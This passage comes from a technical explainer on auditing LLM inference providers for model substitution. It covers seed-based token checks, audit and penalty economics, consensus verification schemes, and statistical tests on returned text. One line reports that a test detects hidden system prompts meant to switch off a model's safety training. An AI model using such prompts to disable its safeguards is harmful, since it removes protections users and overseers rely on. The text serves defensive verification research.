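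Singh's tests used the ten most likely tokens from Llama-3.2-3B. Honest providers scored above 0.999 on both an H100 and an RTX 4090, while an fp8 version scored about 0.15 and a 1-billion-parameter model about 0.006. These results come from the company's own blog post and cover one small model on two GPU types.

Singh also claims that LOGIC catches a provider that processes the prompt with the claimed model but writes the answer with a smaller one, and that TOPLOC misses this because it checks only the prompt. In fact, TOPLOC's fingerprints cover every 32 tokens of the answer. LOGIC catches the substitution only if the provider reports the smaller model's log-probabilities. The provider could instead run the claimed model over the finished answer, at the cost of 0.35 worked out earlier, and report genuine log-probabilities. LOGIC would miss this because, like the fingerprints, its test doesn't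 consider which token the provider chose.

### What the provider has to support

Token-DiFR requires no extra data from the provider, but the verifier needs the model's weights, the exact sampling procedure and the seed. Because it needs the weights, Token-DiFR, like fingerprints, can't be used on closed models except by a company checking its own service. Sampling code is usually a few dozen lines long. vLLM's is public, and vLLM lets users send a seed with each request. A provider with its own sampler would have to disclose it or offer a standard one as an option, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend.

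A provider that chooses its own seed could generate several answers under different seeds and return the one it prefers, and all of them would pass the check. Sending the seed with the user's request prevents this. Song's proof system has a similar limit, since its guarantee does not cover a provider that searches through its own random values.

Other samplers need a different score. Hugging Face's software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number, and picks the token whose interval contains it. In the example, "red" covers 0 to 0.47, "blue" 0.47 to 0.90, and "green" the rest. A random number of 0.46 picks "red", but it is so close to the boundary that another GPU might pick "blue". Karvonen and colleagues propose treating the random number as slightly uncertain and calculating the chance that it falls in the returned token's interval. If the sampler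 is too complicated to calculate this chance directly, the verifier can estimate it by adding small random errors to its logits, repeating the draw perhaps 1,000 times, and counting how often the provider's token comes up.

With greedy decoding, there is no noise to reproduce, and the score is the gap between the top logit and the logit of the returned token. Anyone with the weights can therefore check a provider today by requesting answers at temperature zero. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama-3.1-8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about half a million tokens per service. For comparison, they ran their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model.

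Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit model and the model with an fp8 cache, which is consistent with the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. Such an audit would not catch a provider that is honest only at a temperature of zero.

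### Speculative decoding under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues did not test Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, which their version of vLLM did not support. That omission matters more now that vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM both include it, according to *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026). Speculative decoding preserves the large model's probabilities but not the token that a given seed would otherwise produce. Whether the software accepts a token proposed by the draft model depends on the draft model's probabilities, so updating the draft model can change the text even when the seed and the large model stay the same. An honest provider that used standard speculative decoding would therefore fail a check that expected ordinary Gumbel-max sampling.

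Karvonen and colleagues sketch a solution for speculative decoding. The provider records whether each token was a draft model's proposal that the large model accepted, a replacement for a rejected proposal, or the extra token that the large model adds when it accepts a whole batch. The verifier then runs both models over the text and calculates how likely each token was, given the seed and the recorded origin. The verifier therefore also needs the draft model's weights, and each variant of speculative decoding would need its own version of the check.

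Daliri and colleagues offer a neater solution, which they designed for reproducibility rather than for catching cheats. The draft model and the large model both use Gumbel-max sampling with the same noise. The software accepts the draft model's token if it matches the large model's choice, and otherwise uses the large model's choice. Apart from rounding differences, the final text is what the large model would have produced alone under that seed, so Token-DiFR should work without any knowledge of the draft model.

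This slows generation slightly. When the draft model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the large model's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the standard rule accepts 80% of proposals, and Daliri and colleagues' formula gives 78.3% for shared noise. Shared noise also came close to the standard method in their experiments on generated text.

A provider may adopt such a scheme for speed. *Pando* (2026) uses noise fixed in advance to speed up speculative decoding, since a draft model given the same noise can better predict which token the large model will pick. The system calculates the noise for each position from the text before it, and every final token is the large model's own draw. If the software drew new noise in every round, a proposed token would get extra chances of acceptance, and the text would drift towards the draft model's distribution. A verifier who knew the rule for generating the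 noise could in principle repeat every draw.

Systems that propose several alternative drafts are harder to check. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that in two well-known examples, SpecTr and SpecInfer, acceptance again depends on the draft model's logits. In the paper's alternative method, acceptance doesn't depend on those logits once the drafts are given, but different drafts can still lead to different text, so a verifier would probably need a record of the drafts.

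Honest speculative decoding also adds numerical noise. On an Apple GPU with a quantized model, *Lossless but Not Free* found that processing the last five tokens together instead of one at a time shifted logits by up to about 0.1. That is enough to change "blue" to "red" in the example, so a verifier would have to include speculative runs in its calibration pool before setting a limit.

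## How often must work be re-run, and how large must the penalty be?

Verifiers don't have to check every answer. If a reference run takes a quarter of the computation of the original answer, re-running everything adds 25% to the total computation, while re-running a random 1% of answers adds only 0.25%. Most of a cheating provider's substitutions then go undetected, so the penalty for each failed audit has to be large enough to cancel what the provider saved on the requests that nobody checked.

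### When cheating stops paying

Let the computation for one honest answer cost 1. Suppose a substitute saves the provider s per request, the verifier audits a share q of requests, and an audit detects the substitution with probability d. A provider that fails an audit loses P, which includes its payment for the request. Each cheated request saves s and costs q·d·P on average, so cheating loses money when

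q·d·P > s

If the substitute saves the provider 0.4 per request, the verifier audits 1% of requests, and an audit detects 95% of substitutions, the penalty P must be above 0.4/(0.01 × 0.95), or about 42. On average, the provider cheats about 105 times before it fails an audit, saving about 42 in total.

If a verifier could only refuse the payment of 1.2 for a failed request, it would have to audit much more often, checking at least 35% of requests. Most schemes therefore require a deposit, or stake, that the network can take ("slash"). Even a deposit of 42 is too small if audits are slow, because a provider that cheats on 1,000 requests before the first audit result arrives saves 400 and can lose no more than its deposit. VeriLLM, the network of strangers' machines described by Wang and colleagues, makes a departing provider wait to get its deposit back, so that pending disputes can still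 lead to a fine.

Substitutions that are harder to detect don't always need a larger fine, because they usually save the provider less. With Token-DiFR, a verifier would catch an fp8 KV cache in about 44% of 1,000-token batches. If this cache saved the provider 0.1 per request, a fine of 23 would be enough at the same audit rate.

Honest providers fail some audits too. With a false-alarm rate of f, an honest provider loses q·f·P per request on average. The smallest fine that deters cheating is P = s/(q·d), which makes this loss

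q·f·P = s·f/d

The audit rate doesn't change how much an honest provider can expect to lose to false alarms. A verifier that audits half as often has to double the fine to deter cheating, so an honest provider fails half as often but loses twice as much each time. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 5% costs an honest provider an average of 0.021 per request, about a tenth of its profit if it earns 0.2 per request. A rate of 0.1% costs it 0.0004.

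These losses make honest work slightly less profitable, so the fine must be a little larger than the first formula gives. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the provider's income from cheating with its income from honest work. If false alarms can only happen on audited requests, its condition becomes P > s/(q·(d − f)). A false-alarm rate of 5% raises the minimum fine from 42 to 44.

Partial substitution leaves the break-even fine unchanged, because the savings and the expected fines shrink together. But it does delay detection. If the provider cheats on a share r of requests, the chance that it fails at least one audit in n requests because of a substitution is

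1 − (1 − r·q·d)ⁿ

For r = 0.1 and n = 3,000, this gives about 94%. A provider that cheats on only 1% of requests has a 25% chance of failing an audit over the same period.

An honest provider faces about 30 audits in those 3,000 requests. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it has a 78% chance of failing at least one, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%. A network that expels providers after one failure therefore needs a check with very few false alarms. Alternatively, a second verifier could repeat each failed audit, and the network could fine the provider only if both fail. If the two results were independent, false alarms would fall from 5% to 0.25% and detection from 95% to 90%, and the cost to an honest provider would drop from 0.021 to 0.001 per request. Repeating the audit would help less if the provider's unusual hardware or software caused the false alarm, since the second verifier would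 probably see the same difference.

All these figures assume that the provider cannot tell which requests the verifier will audit, an assumption that a later section examines.

### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, build random audits into the rules of a network in which providers also check one another. For language models, their protocol works as follows:

1. The user sends a request to a randomly chosen provider, which returns the answer with a signed hash of it.
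2. With a fixed probability, the protocol picks a second provider at random to act as verifier. Otherwise the first provider receives its payment and the round ends.
3. The verifier runs the same request with the same sampling seed, and the user compares the two hashes.
4. If the hashes match, both machines receive the normal payment and the user gets part of the fee back, which gives the user a reason to carry out the audit.
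5. If they differ, all the nodes in the network vote on who was dishonest, and a decision needs two-thirds of them. The dishonest party loses its deposit, and the user gets the fee back and a third of that deposit.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Zhang and Wang prove that honesty by everyone is the only equilibrium of this protocol if the audit rate q satisfies

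q > C / ((1 − k)(R + S))

Here C is the cost of computing the answer, R is the payment, S is the deposit at risk, and k is the share of nodes that collude with the provider.

This is the same condition as q·d·P > s. Here s is the whole cost C, as if a false answer cost nothing to produce. The penalty P is R + S, the payment and deposit the provider loses when an audit catches it. The detection probability d is 1 − k, because a colluding verifier lets the false answer pass with probability k. With a payment of 1.2C, a deposit of 150C and 10% of nodes colluding, the network has to audit 0.735% of requests. If the provider uses a substitute that saves only 0.4C, auditing 0.29% would be enough.

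The general protocol can send each audit to several verifiers, so that a false answer passes only if all of them collude. This makes audits more reliable but is an inefficient way to deter cheating. With 10% of nodes colluding, a second verifier lowers the necessary audit rate from 0.735% to about 0.67% but doubles the work per audit, so total audit work rises to about 1.34% of the network's computation.

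The proof depends on the assumption that two parties who don't collude produce matching outputs only if both are honest, so honest outputs have to match exactly. Zhang and Wang plan to achieve this with fixed-point arithmetic and software floating-point operations, but they don't measure how much either would slow down a large model.

Dishonest outputs can match as well. Two strangers might both save money by running the same popular 4-bit copy of the model. With deterministic arithmetic and a shared seed, their hashes would agree, and both would get paid. If most of the network did this, an honest provider's answers would look wrong. The proof assumes this doesn't happen, so a network that uses the protocol needs another way to ensure that verifiers run the right weights.

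The guarantee also covers only providers who care about income from the network. Zhang and Wang set the gain from an undetected false answer equal to the normal payment. *EigenAI* uses a more general condition, in which G is whatever the provider gains from a false answer:

(1 − q)·G − q·S < 0

The audit rate must therefore exceed G/(G + S). With a deposit (S) of 150, this threshold is 0.8% when the gain (G) is 1.2, but 40% when the gain is 100. Large gains are plausible in the uses that *EigenAI* describes, such as programs that trade assets or settle bets in prediction markets.

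### Why would a verifier bother to check?

Many networks leave checking to volunteers. The network accepts an answer unless someone challenges it within a set time, and a successful challenger receives part of the provider's deposit. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) explains the weakness of this arrangement, known as the verifier's dilemma. If the penalties work, no rational provider cheats, so a verifier does best by reporting "pass" without running anything. But if all verifiers do that, cheating becomes profitable again.

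Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of payments can create an equilibrium in which the provider and verifiers are all always honest. The result holds when verifiers report only "pass" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something.

Zhang and Wang calculate a different outcome for opML, an earlier scheme that relies on voluntary challenges. Suppose a check costs C and a successful challenge brings the verifier a net gain of 100C. Checking then pays only if more than one answer in 101 is false. With the payment and deposit from the previous example, cheating pays only if verifiers check less than 0.66% of answers. Neither side gains by changing its behavior when about 1% of answers are false and verifiers check about 0.66% of all answers, so almost all false answers go undetected.

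In this model, a larger fine reduces cheating only if the reward for a successful challenge grows with it, and even then cheating never disappears. The share of false answers depends on that reward and the cost of checking. If the reward stays the same, a larger fine only makes verifiers check less often.

Proof of Sampling avoids the dilemma because the protocol determines when audits happen and pays for them whether or not the provider cheated. The verifier must also submit its own output, so it cannot earn the fee by just reporting "pass".

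Another solution is to plant recognizable faults, or "flags", in a known share of the work and reward verifiers who report them. Verifiers then have something to find even when no provider cheats. However, this requires a trusted party to know where the flags are and judge the reports, so it doesn't work in a network without one.

Zhao and colleagues therefore combine flags with peer prediction, a way of paying people for honest reports when nobody can look up the right answer. Each verifier's payment depends on how its report compares with the reports of other verifiers. A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose 2% of requests contain a flag, checking a request costs 0.25, and two verifiers each earn 0.3 if their reports agree and lose 15 if they differ. If both check honestly, each makes a profit of 0.05 per request. If one always reports "pass" without checking, it disagrees with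 the other on the 2% of requests with flags, and loses on average:

0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 15 = −0.006

Without the flags, the lazy verifier would earn 0.3 nearly every time.

Zhao and colleagues' mechanism guarantees that an honest verifier at least covers its costs, that a false report earns nothing, and that a verifier cannot profit without checking. But each guarantee assumes that the other verifiers are honest. In the example, two verifiers who both always report "pass" earn 0.3 each, six times what each would earn by checking. They also adjust the payments to withstand a limited number of colluding verifiers.

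Numerical noise makes such payments riskier. If rounding differences made the two honest verifiers in the example disagree on 1% of requests, each would lose 0.10 per request instead of earning 0.05. The tolerance therefore has to work for verifiers as well as providers.

### Comparing results byte for byte

*EigenAI* avoids the need for a tolerance by specifying the GPU type, driver, software container, sampling settings and seed in each request. The provider signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. If someone challenges the result in time, a committee reruns the request inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that keep the user's text private. The provider loses its deposit unless at least two-thirds of the committee reproduce its output byte for byte.

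*EigenAI* reports determinism tests in which two H100 machines ran 1,000 prompts, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about one part in ten million. The deterministic kernels for matrix multiplication reached 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, but the slowdown of the whole service may be different.

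Even with this setup, honest machines can produce different bytes. During testing, the developers had to turn on error correction because faulty memory was causing some of the differences, which an exact comparison would have flagged as fraud.

The 10,000 runs tested only honest machines. If the committee compares only text, a compressed model passes whenever it produces the same tokens, which becomes unlikely as answers get longer. In the experiments described earlier, a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B chose a different token at about 8% of positions under a shared seed. If those differences were independent, a 50-token answer would contain at least one differing token about 98% of the time.

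The scheme relies mainly on voluntary challenges, so it faces the verifier's dilemma. *EigenAI* suggests using user fees to fund small rewards for random audits, which cannot themselves lead to a fine. These audits deter cheating only if a provider's failure prompts someone to file a full challenge.

### A tolerance for every operation

TAO, the scheme by Yao and colleagues, allows different GPU types. It sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication, using two kinds of limit.

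The first comes from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Each basic operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. When a program adds n numbers one after another, the error in the total is at most

γ × Σ|xᵢ|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 numbers of size 1, this allows an error of about 1. Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic version, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. It replaces γ with roughly 4u√(n − 1) and allows an error of about 0.06, with confidence above 99.9%.

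These limits hold on any hardware that follows the standard, but real errors are usually much smaller. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured how much results differed between four NVIDIA GPU types on 50 sample inputs per model. For each operation, they recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the 99th percentile. They then took the largest value at each percentile across all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by three. For the transformers they tested, measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

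If a challenger re-runs a request and finds a difference above the measured limits, the challenger and the provider narrow it down to one operation. The provider splits the computation into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first one whose output is outside the limits. The provider then splits that part in the same way, and they repeat the process until one operation remains. For a model with 4,096 operations, this takes 12 rounds if the provider splits the computation in half each time.

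At the end, both sides agree on the inputs to a single operation and disagree only about its output. If the output is outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses without a vote. Otherwise, a committee runs the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured limits. The members need little computing power because they don't run the whole model.

In tests on four models, the challenger needed 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model to find the faulty operation. In normal operation, TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. Both runs in that comparison used 32-bit numbers, but providers usually serve models in 16 bits or fewer. A provider would have to accept the overhead of 32 bits or have the limits measured again for its own number format.

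Yao and colleagues found no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. They also simulated a provider that knows all the limits and tries to change the model's top choice by making small changes to many operations without exceeding any limit. None of the 1,250 attempts on each of three models succeeded against the measured limits, even when the researchers tripled the limits. Up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the probabilistic version of the theoretical limits. The worst-case version is wider, and it allowed up to 12.6% of attempts to succeed on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model.

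These results are good evidence that small changes within the measured limits don't add up to a different answer. The attack tests did not include a smaller or quantized model, though Yao and colleagues expect such substitutions to exceed even the theoretical limits in most cases. The attacks also targeted only one prediction at a time. For longer answers, Yao and colleagues propose finding the first disputed token before splitting the computation, and fixing in advance how the model chooses between nearly tied tokens.

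### Distances between several verifiers

VeriLLM compares whole hidden states within a tolerance and has several verifiers check each request. The network splits a large model into groups of layers, and each verifier recomputes one group by prefill, starting from the hidden states the provider's side recorded.

To stop lazy verifiers from copying the provider's hidden states, Wang and colleagues make each verifier publish a commitment to its own before it receives them. A random function then picks which entries the verifier must reveal. If a share α of a verifier's invented values would fail the comparison, the chance that n random entries include none of those values is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 5%, checking 140 entries brings that chance below 1 in 1,000.

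Wang and colleagues also propose a way to decide among several noisy results. They assume that nearly every honest result lies within some distance ρ of the true one, so two honest results should be at most 2ρ apart. The network links any two verifiers whose results are that close. If a linked group contains more than half of the verifiers, the provider passes when its result is within 2ρ of any member's. For example, suppose the results are single numbers, 2ρ is 0.05, and three verifiers report 1.00, 1.02 and 1.50. The first two form the majority, so a provider that reports 1.04 passes and one that reports 1.20 fails.

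The reported error rates come from the limits on exponents and mantissas described earlier, not from this grouping. The check rejected 1.9% of honest runs and detected 99.85% of attacks. Lowering the limit on differing exponents from 5% to 2% would raise false alarms to 5.2% and detection to 99.97%. A 10% limit would reduce false alarms to 1.4% and detection to 99.59%.

By the formula s·f/d, honest providers pay less in fines when the limit is looser. With s at 0.4, they would pay 0.021 per request at the 2% limit, 0.008 at the chosen 5% and 0.006 at 10%. This holds only for the attacks tested, quantization and lazy verification. A subtler substitution could make detection fall much faster as the limit loosens.

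Elsewhere Wang and colleagues suggest a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, far below the measured 1.9%. A majority vote among three verifiers would reduce the measured rate to about 0.1% if their errors were independent. But all three compare their results with the same provider run, so an unusual run could fail all three checks.

The reported overhead also varies. Wang and colleagues claim that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference, which they calculate by dividing the prompt's length by the combined length of the prompt and answer. In their speed test, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, that formula gives 80%. Generating the answer took 1,278 milliseconds, verification took 33 and recording the result on a blockchain took 15, so checking took 3.5% of the total time. They also give a figure of 0.78%.

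All the measured figures are elapsed times, which understate the extra computation on a busy network, as they did for TOPLOC. If each verifier's run took a quarter of the computation of a well-batched answer, having three verifiers check every request would increase computation by 75%. Having them check a random 1% of requests would increase it by less than 1%.

Wang and colleagues also simulated four kinds of cheating on a network of ten machines. They report detection rates above 99.9% for 8-bit quantization and lazy verification, above 99.8% for forged output, and 100% for answers cut short.

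| | *EigenAI* | TAO, Yao and colleagues | VeriLLM, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier compares | Output bytes | The output of each operation | Hidden states |
| Tolerance | None | Theoretical and measured limits | Fixed limits on exponents and mantissas |
| Accepted hardware | One prescribed GPU type | Any GPU type covered by the measurements | Different types, including Apple and NVIDIA |
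| Reported overhead | Kernels at 95–98% of normal speed | 0.3% longer, in 32 bits | 0.78–3.5% of elapsed time |
| False alarms | None in 10,000 runs | None on 1,000 inputs | 1.9% |
| Cheating tested | None in the determinism tests | Small changes to many operations | Quantization, short answers, forged output, lazy verifiers |

### When verifiers collude

Proof of Sampling appears to withstand a great deal of collusion, assuming that the final vote reaches the right decision. With the payments in the earlier example, the network has to audit only 1.3% of requests if half the nodes collude, and 6.6% if 90% do. A vote needs two-thirds of the nodes to pass, so a group with more than a third can block it, and one with two-thirds can decide it. Since anyone can join the network, a single operator might run many of the nodes.

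The other schemes also depend on honest voters. *EigenAI* assumes that honest parties hold at least two-thirds of the verifiers' stake. Since an output needs the support of two-thirds of the committee, a little over a third of the votes can make an honest provider lose its deposit. TAO requires an honest majority on the committee. It pays members based on the committee's decision, not their own votes, so a member can vote "clean" without running the operation and still get paid.

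Small committees are vulnerable even when most of the network is honest. If 10% of verifiers are dishonest and work together, they have a majority on a random committee of five about 0.9% of the time. If 40% are dishonest, this rises to 32%.

VeriLLM deals with this by letting a rejected provider appeal once to a larger committee. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a provider earns 6 if its answer passes and loses 2 if it accepts a rejection. A successful appeal restores the 6, while a failed one brings the total loss to 10. Appealing is therefore worthwhile only if the provider has more than an even chance of winning, which an honest provider should have and a cheating one should not.

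The second committee may have to be very large. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, it needs about 15 verifiers to keep its error rate below 1% if each has a 90% chance of being honest and accurate. It needs 37 if that chance is 75%, and about 230 if it is 60%.

An appeal by the provider corrects only wrongful rejections, because the provider has no reason to contest a false answer that a dishonest committee accepted. Verifiers who lost the vote can also ask for a second round, but the example payments don't include a reward for doing so. If 40% of verifiers were willing to help the provider cheat, a false answer would pass a committee of five about 32% of the time. The provider would earn about 0.5 per false answer on average, versus nearly 6 for an honest one, so it would gain nothing by cheating just to save computation. But if it had another reason to give false answers, about a third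 of them would reach users as verified.

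## What can be learned from the returned text alone?

Most of the checks described so far need the provider's help, in the form of fingerprints, a shared seed or a deposit. A customer of an ordinary commercial service usually gets only text. One answer reveals little, because the claimed model could have produced almost any sentence. Over many answers, however, how often each wording appears depends on the model's weights. The customer can therefore test whether the provider's answers follow the same probability distribution as the claimed model's.

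Rounding differences between GPUs matter less here than in the earlier checks. They can change which word the software draws in one answer, but they barely change how often that word appears across hundreds of answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compared three models with identical copies on another type of GPU. Two tests set to flag 5% of honest providers flagged the copies between 6% and 14% of the time. Ordinary settings, such as the temperature or a default system prompt, can change the text far more, and providers often don't document them. These tests therefore need to tolerate legitimate differences in settings more than rounding differences.

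Simpler checks, such as the text classifiers and identity questions described earlier, failed to detect quantization. Cai and colleagues found that benchmark scores hardly help either. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit quantized version scored 77.8%.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The verifier sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the provider and to a trusted copy of the claimed model. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. The test measures how much the sets differ and calculates a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The verifier flags the provider if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. The test should flag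 that same share of honest providers. The test's power is the share of substitutions it flags.

Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the claimed model, y and y′ are two answers from the provider to the same prompt, and E is an average. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the same model produced both sets, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

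Suppose the claimed model answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the provider returns "the blue car" and "a blue car". The claimed model's two answers match each other at two positions, and so do the provider's. The four pairs of one claimed-model answer and one provider answer match at 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

The verifier can use a permutation test to check whether 2 is unusually large. It mixes the four answers, splits them into two new pairs and calculates the MMD again. If the source of an answer makes no difference, the original split should look like any other. The other two possible splits both give −1, so the original has the largest MMD of the three. This would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3, and four answers are too few to show a difference. Hundreds of answers allow many more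 splits, so the p-value can become very small. A verifier with its own copy of the model can instead draw many pairs of answer sets from that copy and measure how much they differ, which can give the test more power.

The choice of kernel matters because long answers almost never repeat exactly. A kernel that counts only identical answers would find no matches in a small sample. The Hamming kernel counts partial matches, but it compares each position separately. For example, one model might output "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, while another outputs "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word is equally common at its position in both models, so the MMD between them is zero, and collecting more answers would not reveal the difference.

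Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, asking for continuations of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1. With ten answers per prompt (250 in total), the median power was 77.4%, but power varied widely between models. The table gives the power against copies with compressed weights and against watermarking, in which a provider slightly favours certain words so that it can recognize its own text later.

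| Claimed model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The test flagged the 8-bit Gemma copy no more often than it flagged honest runs of the same model. It detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used non-code prompts. It easily told entirely different models apart. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap except those within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

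### Why partial substitution is harder

All these results assume that the substitute writes every answer. If it writes only a share ρ, the average difference between the two sets is multiplied by ρ. The MMD is the square of that difference, so it is multiplied by ρ². With 20% substitution, only 4% of the original MMD remains. The random error in the MMD is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the verifier would need about 25 times as many to regain the lost power.

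Cai and colleagues tested partial substitution with 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-weight Llama models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the MMD test had always detected these copies when they produced every answer. When they produced only 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags honest providers. On smaller models, it detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy produced every answer. In Cai and colleagues' paper, p is the genuine model's share of the answers in the description of the attack, but the copy's share in the experiment.

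### One answer per prompt

The MMD test also needs several answers to each prompt, so its queries look different from ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test (RUT) needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. For each prompt, the verifier generates 100 answers with its own copy of the claimed model, scores all 101, and finds where the provider's answer ranks.

If the provider runs the claimed model, its answer is another draw from the same source, so the answer's percentile is uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Across 100 prompts, an honest provider's percentiles should spread evenly. A substitute whose answers contain more words that are unlikely under the claimed model produces too many percentiles near 1.

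Log-rank worked best of the five scores that Zhu and colleagues tried. At each position, the claimed model ranks every possible token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the returned tokens' ranks. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0. The verifier breaks ties at random.

The Cramér–von Mises test then measures how evenly the n percentiles are spread:

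ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the percentiles were evenly spaced. With four prompts, these values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.023, while 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.383.

Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with the MMD test on 100 provider answers of up to 30 tokens each. They averaged the power over all substitution shares from 0% to 100%. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05 on this measure.

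| Claimed model and substitute | RUT | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit copy | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit copy | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit copy | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit copy | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.043 |

RUT was better at detecting 4-bit copies, but for the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma it did no better than flagging at random. Prompts about mathematics and programming gave similar results. RUT was much more reliable at detecting hidden system prompts meant to switch off a model's safety training, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

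The extra sensitivity requires more computation. For 100 answers from the provider, the verifier has to generate 10,000 of its own, and it needs the claimed model's weights to score them. The cross-entropy check described earlier avoids this work, but the subject of the prompt matters less with RUT because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

### Allowing for undocumented settings

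RUT and the MMD test both assume that the verifier uses the provider's sampling settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, object that honest services often choose their own temperature, add a default system prompt or apply penalties that discourage repetition. They therefore use a composite null hypothesis, under which they treat a provider as honest if any configuration on a list of legitimate ones explains its answers. Their lists contain 16 to 19 configurations.

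The API-TAIL test relies on a difference between these settings and partial substitution. A changed setting shifts all the answers in a batch together, while a substitute that handles a few requests adds a few odd answers. To measure oddness, the verifier runs the claimed model over each returned answer. The surprisal of a token is −ln(p), the quantity that cross-entropy averages over a text. At each position, the verifier also calculates the average surprisal Hₜ and the variance σₜ² that the model's own choices would have. The score for an answer is

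z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t. The score gives the answer's excess surprisal in standard deviations.

In the earlier example with "red", "blue" and "green", the average surprisal is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.45. The standard deviation of the total surprisal over 30 such positions is about 2.5. A single token with a one-in-10,000 chance has an excess surprisal of about 8.3, which raises the answer's score to about 3.3 if the other tokens are typical.

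The test then has three steps:

1. The verifier recalculates all the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which they add up closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that a different setting would cause.
2. It counts the answers whose score is still above 3.
3. It compares the count with a limit. For each configuration on the list, the verifier simulates honest audits in advance and finds a count that 95% of them don't exceed. The limit is the highest of these counts.

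For 200 requests, the limits were between 5 and 8. If a provider substitutes on 10% of requests, about 20 answers come from the substitute, so a large share of those 20 must look odd for the test to succeed.

Mei and colleagues used the test on services offering Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In one setting, they requested answers of at most 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. In the other, they allowed up to 400 tokens and left the sampling settings to the provider. The table gives the test's power to detect several substitute models. Gemma-4-26B-A4B replaces Gemma-4-31B, and the others replace Qwen3.8-27B.

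| Substitute | Answers | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 100 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests | 25%, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Short | 9% | 19% | 33% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Long | 19% | 41% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Short | 11% | 26% | 42% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
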